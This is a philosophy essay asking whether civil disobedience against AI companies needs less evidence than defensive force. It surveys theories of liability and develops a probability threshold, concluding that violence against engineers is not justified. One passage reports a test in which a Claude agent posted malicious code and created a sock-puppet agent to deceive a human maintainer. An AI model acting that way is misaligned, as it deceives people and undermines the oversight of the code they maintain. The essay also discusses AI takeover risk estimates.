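# Does civil disobedience need less evidence than defensive force when the threat is disputed?

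## What is being compared, and what is in dispute?

Civil disobedience is the deliberate, principled breaking of a law in protest, usually in public, without violence and with a readiness to accept the legal consequences. Defensive force is harming a person to stop a threat they seem to pose to oneself or others. This report compares how much evidence each requires when someone acts against a danger that other informed people doubt. One such dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems that companies are building. Some people believe its development threatens everyone's lives, and a few of them have blockaded company offices or gone on hunger strike. Others who know the technology well think they are mistaken.

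Suppose Ruth and Owen have read the same things and are equally confident that an AI company is endangering everyone alive. Ruth sits in the company's doorway, refuses to move when the police ask, and waits to be arrested. Owen is considering injuring staff so that they cannot continue their work. Most people would condemn Owen's plan, but many who think Ruth is wrong about AI would still find her protest tolerable, perhaps even admirable. One explanation is that injuring people is worse than blocking a door. Another is that Ruth needs less evidence for her act than Owen would need for his. If so, the same belief could justify her protest but fall far short of justifying his assault.

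### Civil disobedience

Most discussion of civil disobedience starts from an account that Hugo Bedau gave in 1961 and John Rawls later built on. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political act against the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. Protesters show their fidelity to law by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. They need not break the law they object to. Ruth, for example, accepts trespass law but breaks it to make a case about something else. Philosophers call this indirect disobedience, and trespass is one of Rawls's examples.

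Nearly every part of this account has its critics, many of whom appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*.

- **Publicity.** Bedau and Rawls want the act to be open and the authorities to have fair notice of it, but Ronald Dworkin objected that notice lets the police prevent the protest, and Kimberley Brownlee accepts even covert acts if the agent takes responsibility afterwards.
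- **Nonviolence.** Brownlee and others drop this requirement, and those who keep it disagree about whether it excludes property damage, hunger strikes and forceful occupations.
- **Conscientiousness.** Robin Celikates points to residents who break the law to keep a highway out of their own neighbourhood, which is hard to square with the picture of the selfless protester.
- **Communication.** Theorists mostly agree that civil disobedients are trying to tell the public or the government something; they disagree about whether protesters may also apply pressure.
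- **Acceptance of punishment.** Howard Zinn saw no reason to submit to punishment for a justified act, and Candice Delmas holds that a civil disobedient must submit to arrest and prosecution but need not plead guilty or keep quiet about the sentence.
- **Fidelity to law.** David Lyons pointed out that some protesters have no reason to respect the legal system they live under.

The dispute about pressure matters most for the comparison with force. Persuasive disobedience aims to change minds. Coercive disobedience aims to stop a policy, or make it harder to continue, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Ruth's sit-in could be either. If she blocks one of six entrances and holds up a placard, she is addressing the public. If she and two hundred others close every entrance for a month, they are trying to halt the work, and would count the month a success even if they convinced nobody. Martin Luther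 King, Jr. thought a movement needed both persuasion and coercion, and wrote of "constructive coercive power". Rawls, by contrast, held that civil disobedience "may warn and admonish" but "is not itself a threat". The more coercive Ruth's protest becomes, the closer its purpose comes to Owen's, and the harder it is to explain a difference in the evidence they need by saying that she is only speaking.

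Many cases fall between these two, including uncivil disobedience, which is principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive. For example, an employee might secretly leak company files and then leave the country. A lower standard of evidence for Ruth would not automatically apply to the leaker.

### Defensive force

Philosophers who permit defensive force usually permit it only under strict conditions, and four of them come up again and again.

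The person harmed must be liable, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost the right not to be harmed in this way. A man who swings an axe at a stranger has lost his right not to be struck by the blow that would stop him. It is much less clear whether an engineer is liable if her code contributes, along with the work of thousands of others, to a danger that she sincerely denies. Theorists disagree about how much responsibility or fault liability requires. The people who clean the engineer's office are not liable on any plausible account.

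Force must also be necessary, so it is ruled out if gentler means would have a comparable chance of averting the threat. This condition assumes that the force would do some good. Injuring a few engineers would not, because it would leave the company, its competitors and all of their code in place.

Proportionality limits defensive harm to what the threatened harm can justify, so nobody may shoot a pickpocket to save a wallet. When someone believes that everyone's life is at stake, this condition rules out very little, because almost any injury looks small next to the death of everyone. That is one reason to worry about such beliefs and to examine the evidence for them closely.

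Finally, the threat must be imminent, meaning already under way or about to begin. Some philosophers treat imminence only as a sign of necessity, since a distant threat normally leaves time to call the police or change the law. But many legal systems make it a separate requirement.

Owen's plan fails these conditions on almost any view, even if he is right about AI. This complicates the comparison, because if injuring the staff would be wrong even if the danger were certain, its wrongness doesn't show how much evidence defensive force needs. A fair test needs an artificial case in which only the evidence is in doubt: the force would work, nothing gentler would, and the person it is used against is liable if the danger is real. We could then ask how good Owen's evidence would have to be, and whether Ruth could act on less. An attack on an AI company's staff is very unlikely to fit this case.

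Lawyers also use "necessity" to name a defence that excuses or justifies a crime someone commits to prevent a greater harm. Ruth might plead it against a charge of trespass, and a court would then have to decide how her belief affects that defence.

### Facts, evidence and beliefs

A man sees smoke pouring out of his neighbour's window and breaks down the door. There is no fire; the neighbour is testing a smoke machine for a party.

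The man's act was wrong in the fact-relative sense, because he wrecked a door for nothing. It was right in the evidence-relative sense, because smoke from a window usually means fire and someone might have died if he had waited. If the neighbour had told him about the machine that morning and he had not bothered to listen, his act would no longer be right relative to his evidence. It would still be right in the belief-relative sense, which depends only on what the agent believes, because he would still sincerely think the house was burning. Derek Parfit named these three senses in *On What Matters* (2011).

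The question about Ruth and Owen mainly concerns the evidence-relative sense. In the fact-relative sense, their evidence makes no difference, because permissibility depends only on whether the company really is dangerous. The belief-relative sense is too lenient to be useful here, since it would permit a man to attack his postman after concluding from a dream that the postman is a murderer. Sincerity may soften our opinion of someone, but it cannot determine whether an act is permissible when other people have to live with the results.

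### Three readings of one claim

A belief has more warrant the better the believer's evidence supports it and the more care the believer took in forming it. The lower-warrant claim is that civil disobedience needs less warrant than defensive force. People who accept this claim may be accepting quite different things, even though it sounds like common sense when stated so briefly.

They may mean that a lower probability is enough. Every act of this kind has a threshold, the lowest probability of the threat being real at which the act becomes permissible. On this probability reading, Ruth's sit-in might be permissible when her evidence makes the danger one chance in ten, while even the artificial version of Owen's assault would need nineteen in twenty. (The figures are invented; the claim is only that hers is lower.)

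They may instead mean how much someone must check before acting. A duty to check is a duty to take reasonable steps, before disobeying, to avoid acting on a mistaken claim. On this reading, Ruth may sit down after reading a handful of serious sources, whereas Owen would have to seek out the best objections, put them to people who know more than he does, and wait for their answers. How much someone has checked is separate from how probable their evidence makes the threat. A factory worker who hears a reliable colleague shout that the boiler is about to burst has strong evidence without having checked anything, while a researcher may study a danger for twenty years and conclude that it is real but has only a one-in-ten chance of coming about.

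Or they may mean that being wrong is less serious. If the company turns out to be harmless, Ruth has wasted its staff's morning and some police overtime, and she can apologise and pay a fine. Owen has maimed people who threatened nobody. This error reading is surely true of the two acts as described, but it doesn't by itself show that Ruth may act on weaker evidence. A man who takes someone else's umbrella, thinking it might be his own, does very little harm, but a fifty-fifty chance that it is his does not entitle him to take it. The smaller harm done by a mistake may well be why a lower probability suffices, or why less checking is due, but that needs an argument. If the error reading is the only true one, a mistaken Ruth has still done wrong, though a less serious wrong than Owen's.

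Ruth might also be defended without appealing to warrant, on the ground that she has a right to protest as she does. A right to act protects a person from interference even when the act is wrong, much as citizens have a right to vote for a bad candidate on a whim, whereas a justification makes the act permissible. Someone who says "she was entitled to do it" could mean either, and the evidence Ruth needs for a right may differ a good deal from what she needs for a justification.

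### What informed people dispute about AI

Ruth and Owen hold a disputed threat belief, meaning that they believe a grave danger exists but informed people who have considered the evidence reject or doubt that belief. How much dispute there is depends on exactly what they believe. "This company is endangering everyone" could mean that the systems it already runs might kill people on a vast scale, or that its work is leading towards systems that might, much as a firm endangers a town by building a faulty dam above it while the reservoir is still dry.

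The closest outside scrutiny of existing systems has been fairly reassuring. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July 2026 was low, but chiefly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that sort of damage. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence.

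That reassurance weakens as the models improve. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The company had also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Present systems also sometimes behave badly. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It then created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user, to help persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. This behaviour is alarming and is evidence about what a more powerful system might do, but it falls far short of a threat to everyone's life.

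The gravest warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. Field's article covers the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where Paul Christiano spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person who tried to stop them would have as little hope as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

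Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, go further. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) hold that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. This claim is also conditional on someone building such a system.

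METR and Christiano do not contradict each other, because the July models could be nearly harmless in this respect and the risk over the following three years could still be high. If Ruth fears the next few generations of models, someone who cites METR's verdict to show that she is deluded has misunderstood her. Nor can Owen cite Christiano to show that the staff are attacking anyone now. A danger that depends on systems nobody has built is hard to reconcile with the imminence condition for defensive force, but people can properly protest against a policy years before the harm.

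The disagreement is about that future. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, on which many forecasts of explosive progress rest. But they reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle to transforming the world. They think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens, and that society should rely on many defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They note that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume, as its chief executives do, that those obstacles will be overcome.

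The two sides can draw different lessons from the same evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano explained his change of view by pointing to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, which presumably include mathematics with computer-checked proofs. But they see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, and report that in their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Christiano's timetable looks much more plausible if that gap closes soon. If it persists, the danger may be years further off, or may take a form that institutions have time to deal with.

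More study will not settle the matter quickly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and notes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to seize control. Even one expert can give different estimates. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also as saying, in April 2024, that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

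It is easy to read too much into these figures. Christiano's 10% is the probability of a takeover, not of everyone dying. It covers the whole industry, so it does not measure how much of the danger comes from the one company whose doorway Ruth is sitting in. It is also one man's estimate, which he gave as a private citizen, and Constantin reports his admission that his call for companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now is not a widely held view. A person who adopted the figure would also have to accept that there is about a 90% chance of no takeover over the next year. On the probability reading of the lower-warrant claim, a 10% chance might be enough to justify a sit-in, but it is hard to see how it could justify an assault.

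The checking reading has a different difficulty, because outsiders cannot see much of the evidence. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who had seen it. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ruth and Owen have no such access, so however diligent they are, their belief must rest largely on the word of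 experts who disagree with one another.

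## How much evidence does defensive force require?

A man's car breaks down on a stormy night in a remote area, and he knocks at the nearest house to ask to use the phone. His identical twin, a notorious murderer, has just escaped from prison and may be hiding nearby. The frightened resident opens the door, mistakes the visitor for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife.

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, allows that the resident may be acting reasonably. Even so, most people think the visitor may kill the resident if he has no other way to save himself. That would be hard to understand if the resident's evidence had taken away the visitor's right to life. People become liable through their own conduct, and the visitor has only knocked on a door. He poses no threat, so he has lost no rights, and the resident wrongs him by attacking, however good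 the evidence was.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), someone who is liable, such as a jealous man trying to murder a rival, cannot complain about the force that stops him, claim compensation for it or fight back. The innocent visitor can do all three, and so could the engineers Owen is thinking of injuring if their work turns out to be harmless.

Harming someone who keeps all their rights can still be permissible as a lesser evil. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, many philosophers think a bystander may divert it onto a side track where it will kill one workman. But the workman's right still counts against diverting the trolley, so the good has to be much greater than the harm. Killing one innocent person to save another would not meet that standard, and the resident with the knife is not saving anybody.

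### When is a mistake reasonable?

An excuse, unlike a justification, removes the blame for an act but leaves the act wrong. In *Self-Defense and Culpability*, McMahan (2005) uses two cases to argue that a mistaken defender has only an excuse. In one, a man kills a woman because he reasonably believes she is about to shoot him, but she is an actor in a play and her gun is unloaded. In the other, a woman puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chambers, points the gun at a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, but the chamber was empty. Most people think the man was justified in the second case but not in the first. McMahan treats the cases alike. He argues that each man acted reasonably and deserves no blame, but killed someone who was not going to harm him, and that not knowing this does not make the killing right.

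On this view, no amount of evidence makes it permissible to kill a person who poses no threat. Evidence determines only whether the killer acted reasonably. McMahan accepts the awkward result that people who must act under uncertainty may be unable to find out in advance what is permissible, only what is reasonable. In his terms, then, asking how good Owen's evidence must be means asking when an attack would be reasonable.

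A sincere belief that force is needed is not enough to justify using it. McMahan imagines a man who mistakes someone's attempt to pinch him for a deadly attack, fails to notice that he could safely walk away, and kills the person with a blow to the head. If even careless beliefs about the need for force could justify him, he would have no moral reason to get them right. McMahan thinks a defender who makes no effort to test such beliefs is failing morally. Someone who feels a hand on his arm may have a second to test them, while Owen has months. Since informed people deny that the danger is as he describes, he would at least have to find out why.

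McMahan also explains why the innocent visitor may fight back. On the responsibility account, people become liable when they act without objective justification and are morally responsible for the resulting threat of unjust harm, even if they are not to blame. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver is liable because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. But a man is not liable if a villain has secretly rigged his phone to set off a bomb, because he could not have foreseen that making a call would endanger anyone.

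A person who uses force on a disputed belief is much more like the driver than the man with the phone. Because informed people doubt his belief, he has been warned that he may be about to injure someone harmless. If he is wrong, he is responsible for the threat he poses, and others may use proportionate force to stop him. But the engineer has been warned too. If AI is as dangerous as Owen thinks, she can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen it, when people as prominent as Christiano and Hinton have said so publicly.

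Some philosophers think this treats mistaken defenders too harshly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the twin case in which the escaped murderer kills children and the resident is a parent. Her evidence indicates that she is morally required to use force. It seems unfair to say that she gambled and must bear the loss, since gambles are normally optional. Owen might feel that he has a similar duty. The objection gives some reason not to treat the parent as liable, but it doesn't show that the man at the door has lost his rights.

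Jonathan Quong agrees that the resident is liable, but for another reason. *Mortal Mistakes* (Christie 2022) examines his theory, which comes from his book *The Morality of Defensive Force*. Quong holds that the resident's attack is permissible relative to the evidence, but only on the assumption that the visitor lacks a right not to be attacked. The resident is liable because that assumption is false. Quong says that people who treat others as lacking rights go out on a "moral limb" and should bear the consequences if they are mistaken. Careful driving would be permissible even if every pedestrian had all the usual rights, so Quong thinks that the unlucky driver is not liable.

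On Quong's theory, then, strong evidence could give Owen permission to act, and disagreement among informed people would matter because it affects how strong his evidence is. But if he turned out to be wrong, the engineer could still defend herself against him even if he had permission to act, and he could not object on the grounds that his evidence was strong.

This theory has a gap that matters for beliefs about catastrophe. Owen could say that the engineers keep all their rights, but that injuring a few people is a lesser evil than letting everyone die. If he were wrong about the danger, his mistake would not be the kind that creates liability on Quong's account. Christie raises a similar objection with the case of Albert, who diverts a trolley to kill Betty because he hates her. The evidence suggests that diverting it will save five people, but Albert ignores this, and the five were never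 in danger. Quong's account implies that Albert is not liable, because the evidence would permit diverting the trolley without assuming that Betty lacks rights, and this is hard to believe. It would also be strange if Owen's victims lost their right to resist him because he had conceded that they were innocent.

### Why high probability may not be enough

In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger (2021) gives a pair of cases that cast doubt on the idea that better evidence always makes a mistake more reasonable.

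In one case, Dahlia is walking home alone at night when a man called Alex begins to follow her. He stops when she stops, follows when she speeds up, and rushes at her in an alley. She tasers him, but he only wanted to frighten her. In the other case, an extraordinarily reliable source wrongly tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is a skilled assassin who intends to kill her, and that her only chance is to disable him before he begins. When Alishan comes up to shake her hand, she tasers him.

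Most people think Alishan has been wronged and Alex has not. Yet the dignitary may well have had the better evidence. To deal with people like Alex, McMahan and Quong both add a clause to their theories under which those who are responsible for appearing to pose a threat have no complaint if others react to it. Bolinger tries to explain why such a clause is fair.

If all defenders relied on their own judgment, nervous people would hurt others too readily to protect themselves, while careful people would run greater risks. The mistakes would also fall mostly on groups that others already fear. Bolinger describes a woman at a cash machine who knows the local crime statistics, sees a black man reach into his coat and tasers him as he takes out his wallet. The statistics may support her suspicion, but he could have avoided arousing it only by staying away from cash machines. A fair rule has to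 rely on evidence that people can reasonably avoid giving.

Bolinger therefore calls a mistake reasonable only if the apparent attacker did something that publicly signals aggression, such as aiming a gun at someone. Members of the community must know what the signal means and normally be able to avoid giving it without undue burden. The defender must also have made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and have no evidence that undermines the signal. Finally, the defender must use only force that would have been permissible if the threat had been real.

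Owen's position is close to the dignitary's, except that his sources contradict one another. An engineer who goes to work at an AI company gives no recognised signal of aggression, largely because the threat from AI is disputed. People cannot know that a job marks them as attackers when informed members of their own community deny that it threatens anyone. Avoiding the job might also require a significant sacrifice. Bolinger argues that nobody can reasonably demand that others give up a permissible project that is central to how they see themselves. Owen would reply that a project that endangers everyone is not permissible, but he would be assuming the danger that the engineer disputes.

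Bolinger's account does not forbid force against real threats that come without a signal. If Alishan had been an assassin, the dignitary could have been permitted to stop him. The account determines who has a complaint when the defender is wrong. It implies that if Owen used force against the engineer and his disputed belief about AI was false, the engineer would have a complaint, even if Owen's evidence had made the belief very probable.

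In *Risky Killing* (2017), Seth Lazar argues that probability also affects how serious a wrong the victim suffers. In his example, a demolition worker called Allie hears on the radio that a sniper is firing into a crowd from the building she is about to destroy. Through a telescope, she sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle. She is 99% sure that he is the sniper, so she blows up the building and kills him, but he was actually holding a camera. In another version, the radio does not say where the shots are coming from, and she can barely make out a figure on the roof. She thinks there is a 20% chance that he is the sniper, and kills him anyway.

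The man is innocent and dies in both versions. Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him more gravely in the second, since acting on such weak grounds shows much less respect for his life. It also makes him less secure, because his safety depends more on luck when others are willing to kill him on a slight suspicion. If this is right, the strength of the grounds for a killer's belief affects how gravely the victim is wronged as well as how much the killer is to blame.

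Lazar measures disrespect by the probability that the agent sincerely and sanely assigns to the threat being real. Suppose two people attack after reading the same evidence, which supports a 20% chance of a real threat. One accepts that figure, while the other stubbornly believes the chance is 99%. On Lazar's view, the stubborn one shows less disrespect. That may be true of their attitudes, but stubbornness doesn't give anyone permission to attack. Permission relative to the evidence depends on the probability that the evidence supports, which is 20% for both of them.

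### A simple threshold

None of this gives a figure. A fixed standard borrowed from criminal trials, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, would provide one, but Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, argues that such a standard faces insurmountable obstacles. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, raises the worry that there seems to be no reason to set any fixed threshold at one probability rather than another. Lazar thinks it more promising to bring moral constraints into decision theory, which weights each outcome by its probability. In a very simple version, the stakes set the threshold.

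Let p be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that the threat is real and that the person they would harm is liable. Four other quantities matter:

- H is the harm done to an innocent person if the belief is false.
- B is the harm prevented if the belief is true and the act works.
- e is the chance that the act works.
- w is the extra weight on harming an innocent person, compared with failing to prevent a harm of the same size.

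If the belief is true, the act has a chance e of preventing B. Since the belief has probability p, the expected benefit is p × e × B. If the belief is false, the act inflicts H on someone innocent, and this counts w times over. The expected cost is therefore (1 − p) × w × H. The benefit is at least as great as the cost when

peB ≥ (1 − p)wH.

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(wH + eB) ≥ wH. The lowest probability that satisfies this condition is

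**p\* = wH / (wH + eB).**

Suppose that a defender must kill one person to save another, and that the killing is certain to work if the threat is real. H and B are then equal, and e is 1. If harming an innocent person counts ten times as much as failing to save one, w is 10 and p\* is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two count equally, w is 1 and p\* is 0.5. Nearly everyone who rejects killing when there is a 50% chance that the threat is real must therefore think that w is greater than 1. If w is 10 but the killing has only a 50% chance of working, e is 0.5 and p\* rises to about 0.95.

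The value of w is a moral judgment, and the figure of 10 is only an illustration. Intuitions about other cases limit w somewhat. Someone who would divert the trolley, killing one person to save five, cannot consistently set w above 5 in that case. But the death on the track is a side effect, whereas Owen would harm people on purpose, which many philosophers think is worse. In an interview with Public Ethics Radio, Quong argues that we may harm innocent people when this is necessary to save ourselves from serious harm, which would lower w for self-defence. He was talking about people who pose a threat without being responsible for it, such as an unconscious person falling from a cliff. It is much less clear that a defender may favour his own life over that of someone who poses no threat.

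We can also use the formula in reverse, to infer how much weight people give to a death from the risks they accept. In another of Lazar's demolition cases, Allie destroys a building for profit when she thinks there is an 80% chance that someone is inside. Lazar infers that she values avoiding the death at no more than 1.25 times the profit. Similarly, a defender who would kill one person to save one other at a probability of 0.2 must set w at 0.25 or less, giving an innocent person's death at the defender's hands at most a quarter of the weight of the death prevented.

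If Lazar is right that better evidence makes a mistaken killing less wrong, w should fall as p rises. One illustration in *Risky Killing* gives killing an innocent person a disvalue of 100 if the killer is certain of their innocence, falling steadily to 50 if the killer is certain that they are liable. Suppose the life saved is worth 10 on the same scale. Then w falls from 10 to 5, and the threshold for one life against one life falls from 0.91 to about 0.85. This is a meaningful drop, but the defender still needs strong evidence.

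Suppose Owen's own reading of the evidence makes a threat 95% likely, but equally well-informed people put it at 5%. If he gives both estimates equal weight, he arrives at 50%. To stay above 0.91, he would have to give theirs less than a twentieth of the total weight. He may have good reason to do that if he knows that they are lying or have overlooked something important. Without such a reason, a serious dispute among informed people will usually be enough to rule out killing one person to save one other.

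### What the formula leaves out

The calculation compares using force with doing nothing, so it leaves out necessity. Someone could be 99% likely to be right about an attacker and still act wrongly by shooting him when locking the door would have been enough.

The threshold also leaves out time. A defender who has to act now must rely on the evidence available, but someone facing a distant danger can wait and learn more. Meeting the threshold today therefore does not show that acting today is permissible, which is part of the reason for the imminence condition.

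The formula also assumes that the wrong of harming an innocent person can be weighed against benefits. Some people think that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong whatever good it would do, so no finite value of w is high enough for them. As w increases, p\* approaches 1, and since almost nobody is certain, defensive killing is almost never permissible on their view. Lazar regards this as a serious problem for near-absolute prohibitions because they seem to lead to pacifism, though a pacifist might accept that conclusion.

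The threshold p\* also doesn't reflect how the defender got the evidence or who should bear the risk of a mistake. Dahlia and the dignitary could have the same probability, stakes and threshold, even though only one of them wrongs the person she tasers. The formula also leaves out the harm done to a liable attacker and to bystanders, who may get hurt whether the belief is true or false. It would need more terms to include these harms, as well as a fairness condition that may not fit into the formula at all.

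The formula still shows how the threshold depends on the stakes. A smaller H lowers the threshold, which is why a blockade might seem to need less evidence than an assault. A larger B also lowers it, and B has no upper limit. This is a concern when the formula is applied to the end of the world, because B could be so large that very little evidence would meet the threshold.

### Threats that are remote, indirect or collective

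In a street attack, the victim can usually see who is swinging the axe, so if the threat is real, there is little doubt about who is responsible. With a danger like the one Owen fears, p depends on whether the danger is real, whether this company's work will contribute to it, and whether this particular engineer is responsible enough to be liable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first is 95% likely, the second is 70% likely if the first is true, and the third is 50% likely if both are. The probability that all three are true is only about 33%. A person can therefore be nearly certain that the danger is real but far from certain that a given individual is liable.

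The last question is partly moral, so more facts about AI will not settle it. McMahan thinks that people can sometimes be responsible for harm that others choose to do. An official who invents bad legal arguments that make torture possible may be liable to defensive harm, even though someone else does the torturing. But a murderer's mother is not liable for having had a child, although the murder would not have happened otherwise. McMahan does not try to say exactly which causal connections make someone liable. An engineer who improves a training method seems to fall between these two cases. She contributes something that a dangerous system might need, but other people decide what to build with it, whether to test it properly and whether to release it.

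The danger also lies in the future. McMahan leaves open whether someone who now intends to kill an innocent person later is already liable, and whether it matters if the intention depends on conditions that may never arise. The engineer is an even harder case, because she doesn't intend to kill anyone and sincerely expects her work not to kill anyone.

When thousands of people contribute to a danger, it is hard to decide how much responsibility makes someone liable to defensive force. Lazar raised this problem about war in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010). If a small contribution is enough, many civilians are liable along with the soldiers, but if much more is required, many of the soldiers are not liable either. The same problem arises with AI companies. A low threshold would include investors, chip makers and perhaps paying customers, while a high one might leave only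 a few executives, and harming them might not stop the danger.

Competition between companies makes this worse. Some philosophers hold that people can be liable only to harm that averts a threat they contributed to. On that view, an engineer at one company is not liable to force meant to prevent a disaster that another company would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against this limit. Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne, who can survive only by using each of them as a shield against the other's hit man. This seems permissible. But Evelyn and Fred are both trying to have Wayne murdered, and making engineers liable for whatever their competitors do would require a much broader principle.

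Necessity is harder to establish for similar reasons. The victim of a street attack may have to fight back or die. People who fear a future system can argue with its makers, publish evidence, sue, strike, campaign for laws or protest, and many others can do the same over months or years. Owen would have to show that these methods were less likely to work than injuring people, or so much less effective that the injuries were worth it. His plan has very little chance of working. If the stakes are one life against one life and w is 10, a plan with a 1% chance of success has a threshold of about 0.999.

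## Does doing less harm lower the evidence a protest needs?

The most natural reason to think Ruth needs less evidence than Owen is that a mistake of hers would do less harm. Most of the harm she does is temporary, so if better evidence turns up next month, she can stop and little will have been lost. She could also compensate people for much of the time they lost, whereas nobody can compensate the dead. Similarly, a head teacher will evacuate a school because of an anonymous phone call that is probably a hoax, but the same call would not justify shooting a suspect.

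This doesn't excuse the man who took the umbrella, because a small harm can make weak evidence good enough only if there is something important to gain. He was only trying to stay dry, while Ruth and the head teacher are trying to save lives.

The head teacher does have one advantage over Ruth, because looking after the pupils is her job. Bryan (2023) argues in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Civil Disobedience* that political institutions can appeal to their own legitimacy when they burden people, but protesters cannot, so they owe a separate justification to the people each protest burdens.

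### A blockade in numbers

A smaller harm lowers the threshold, p\* = wH / (wH + eB), if the other terms stay the same. Here H is the harm done by a mistake, B is the harm prevented by success, e is the chance of success, and w is the extra weight on harming the innocent.

Suppose a blockade keeps 200 workers out of their building for two hours each, so that H is 400 hours. Let B be a single death, counted as 400,000 hours, or about 45 years of life. If w is 10, as before, then wH is 4,000 hours. Now suppose that, if the danger is real, the blockade has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the death. Then eB is also 4,000 hours, and

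**p\* = 4,000 / (4,000 + 4,000) = 0.5.**

If the chance of success is 1 in 10, eB is 40,000 hours and p\* falls to about 0.09. Ruth could then act on a belief that is probably false. But if the chance is 1 in 1,000, p\* rises to 0.91, the same threshold as for killing one person when doing so is certain to save another. The blockade does a thousandth of the harm but has a thousandth of the chance of working. These differences cancel out, so a mild act that will probably achieve nothing can need as much evidence as a drastic act that is sure to succeed.

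This matters because mild acts often achieve nothing. Losing two hours will not stop a company from building anything, so nearly all of Ruth's chance of success depends on the attention she attracts. Attention can also backfire. In Justice Everywhere's *Is disruptive climate activism morally controversial?*, Temi Ogunye quotes the British politician Ed Miliband calling some road blocks "deeply counterproductive" because they risked alienating people the cause needed. If a protest is as likely to set its cause back as to advance it, e is effectively zero and no realistic amount of evidence is enough.

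Ogunye replies that an unpopular group can still get a hearing for its cause. After Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, occupied sites across London in April 2019, public concern about the environment surged and then stayed fairly high, although 49% of people viewed the group negatively and 29% positively. The timing doesn't prove that the protests caused the surge, but the example is a good reason not to infer that a protest has failed because people dislike it.

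Ruth also fears something far worse than one death. If B were the death of everyone alive, p\* would be tiny even if the blockade had only a one in a billion chance of preventing it. But nobody can tell whether a particular blockade's chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and p\* would depend almost entirely on that guess. Such a large stake would also lower Owen's threshold, so it cannot explain why Ruth's is lower than his.

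The weight of 10 may be too high for lost time. It came from a case about killing, and people constantly delay one another without thinking they need a special reason. Ogunye points out that a strong candidate for a job inconveniences all the other applicants and owes them no justification. On this view, inconvenience needs justifying only when it threatens an interest important enough for rights to protect. A march that makes someone take a longer route home doesn't do this, but an occupation that shuts them out of their home for days does. Being kept out of an office for two hours falls in between. If the weight w is 1 for such a delay, a blockade with a 1 in 100 chance of success has a threshold of about 0.09 instead of 0.5.

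### Who can be made to wait?

Smaller harms also help Ruth in a way the threshold doesn't reflect, because p depends partly on whether the people she burdens are liable. It probably takes much less responsibility to become liable to a two-hour delay than to a broken leg.

Lim (2023) supports a similar view in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*. He argues that people who contribute to an injustice lose their right against interference with the activities that cause it, but do not automatically lose their right against being harmed. What protesters may do to them depends on what would reduce the injustice, and the burden must be proportionate and no greater than necessary. So an engineer who bears too little responsibility to justify injuring her might still have no complaint if protesters block a door.

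In the earlier example, p was only about 33%, partly because there was at most a 50% chance that the engineer was liable to injury. If there is instead a 90% chance that she is liable to a short delay, p rises to about 60%. So Ruth may have a lower threshold and also reach it more easily, although she and Owen have the same evidence about AI.

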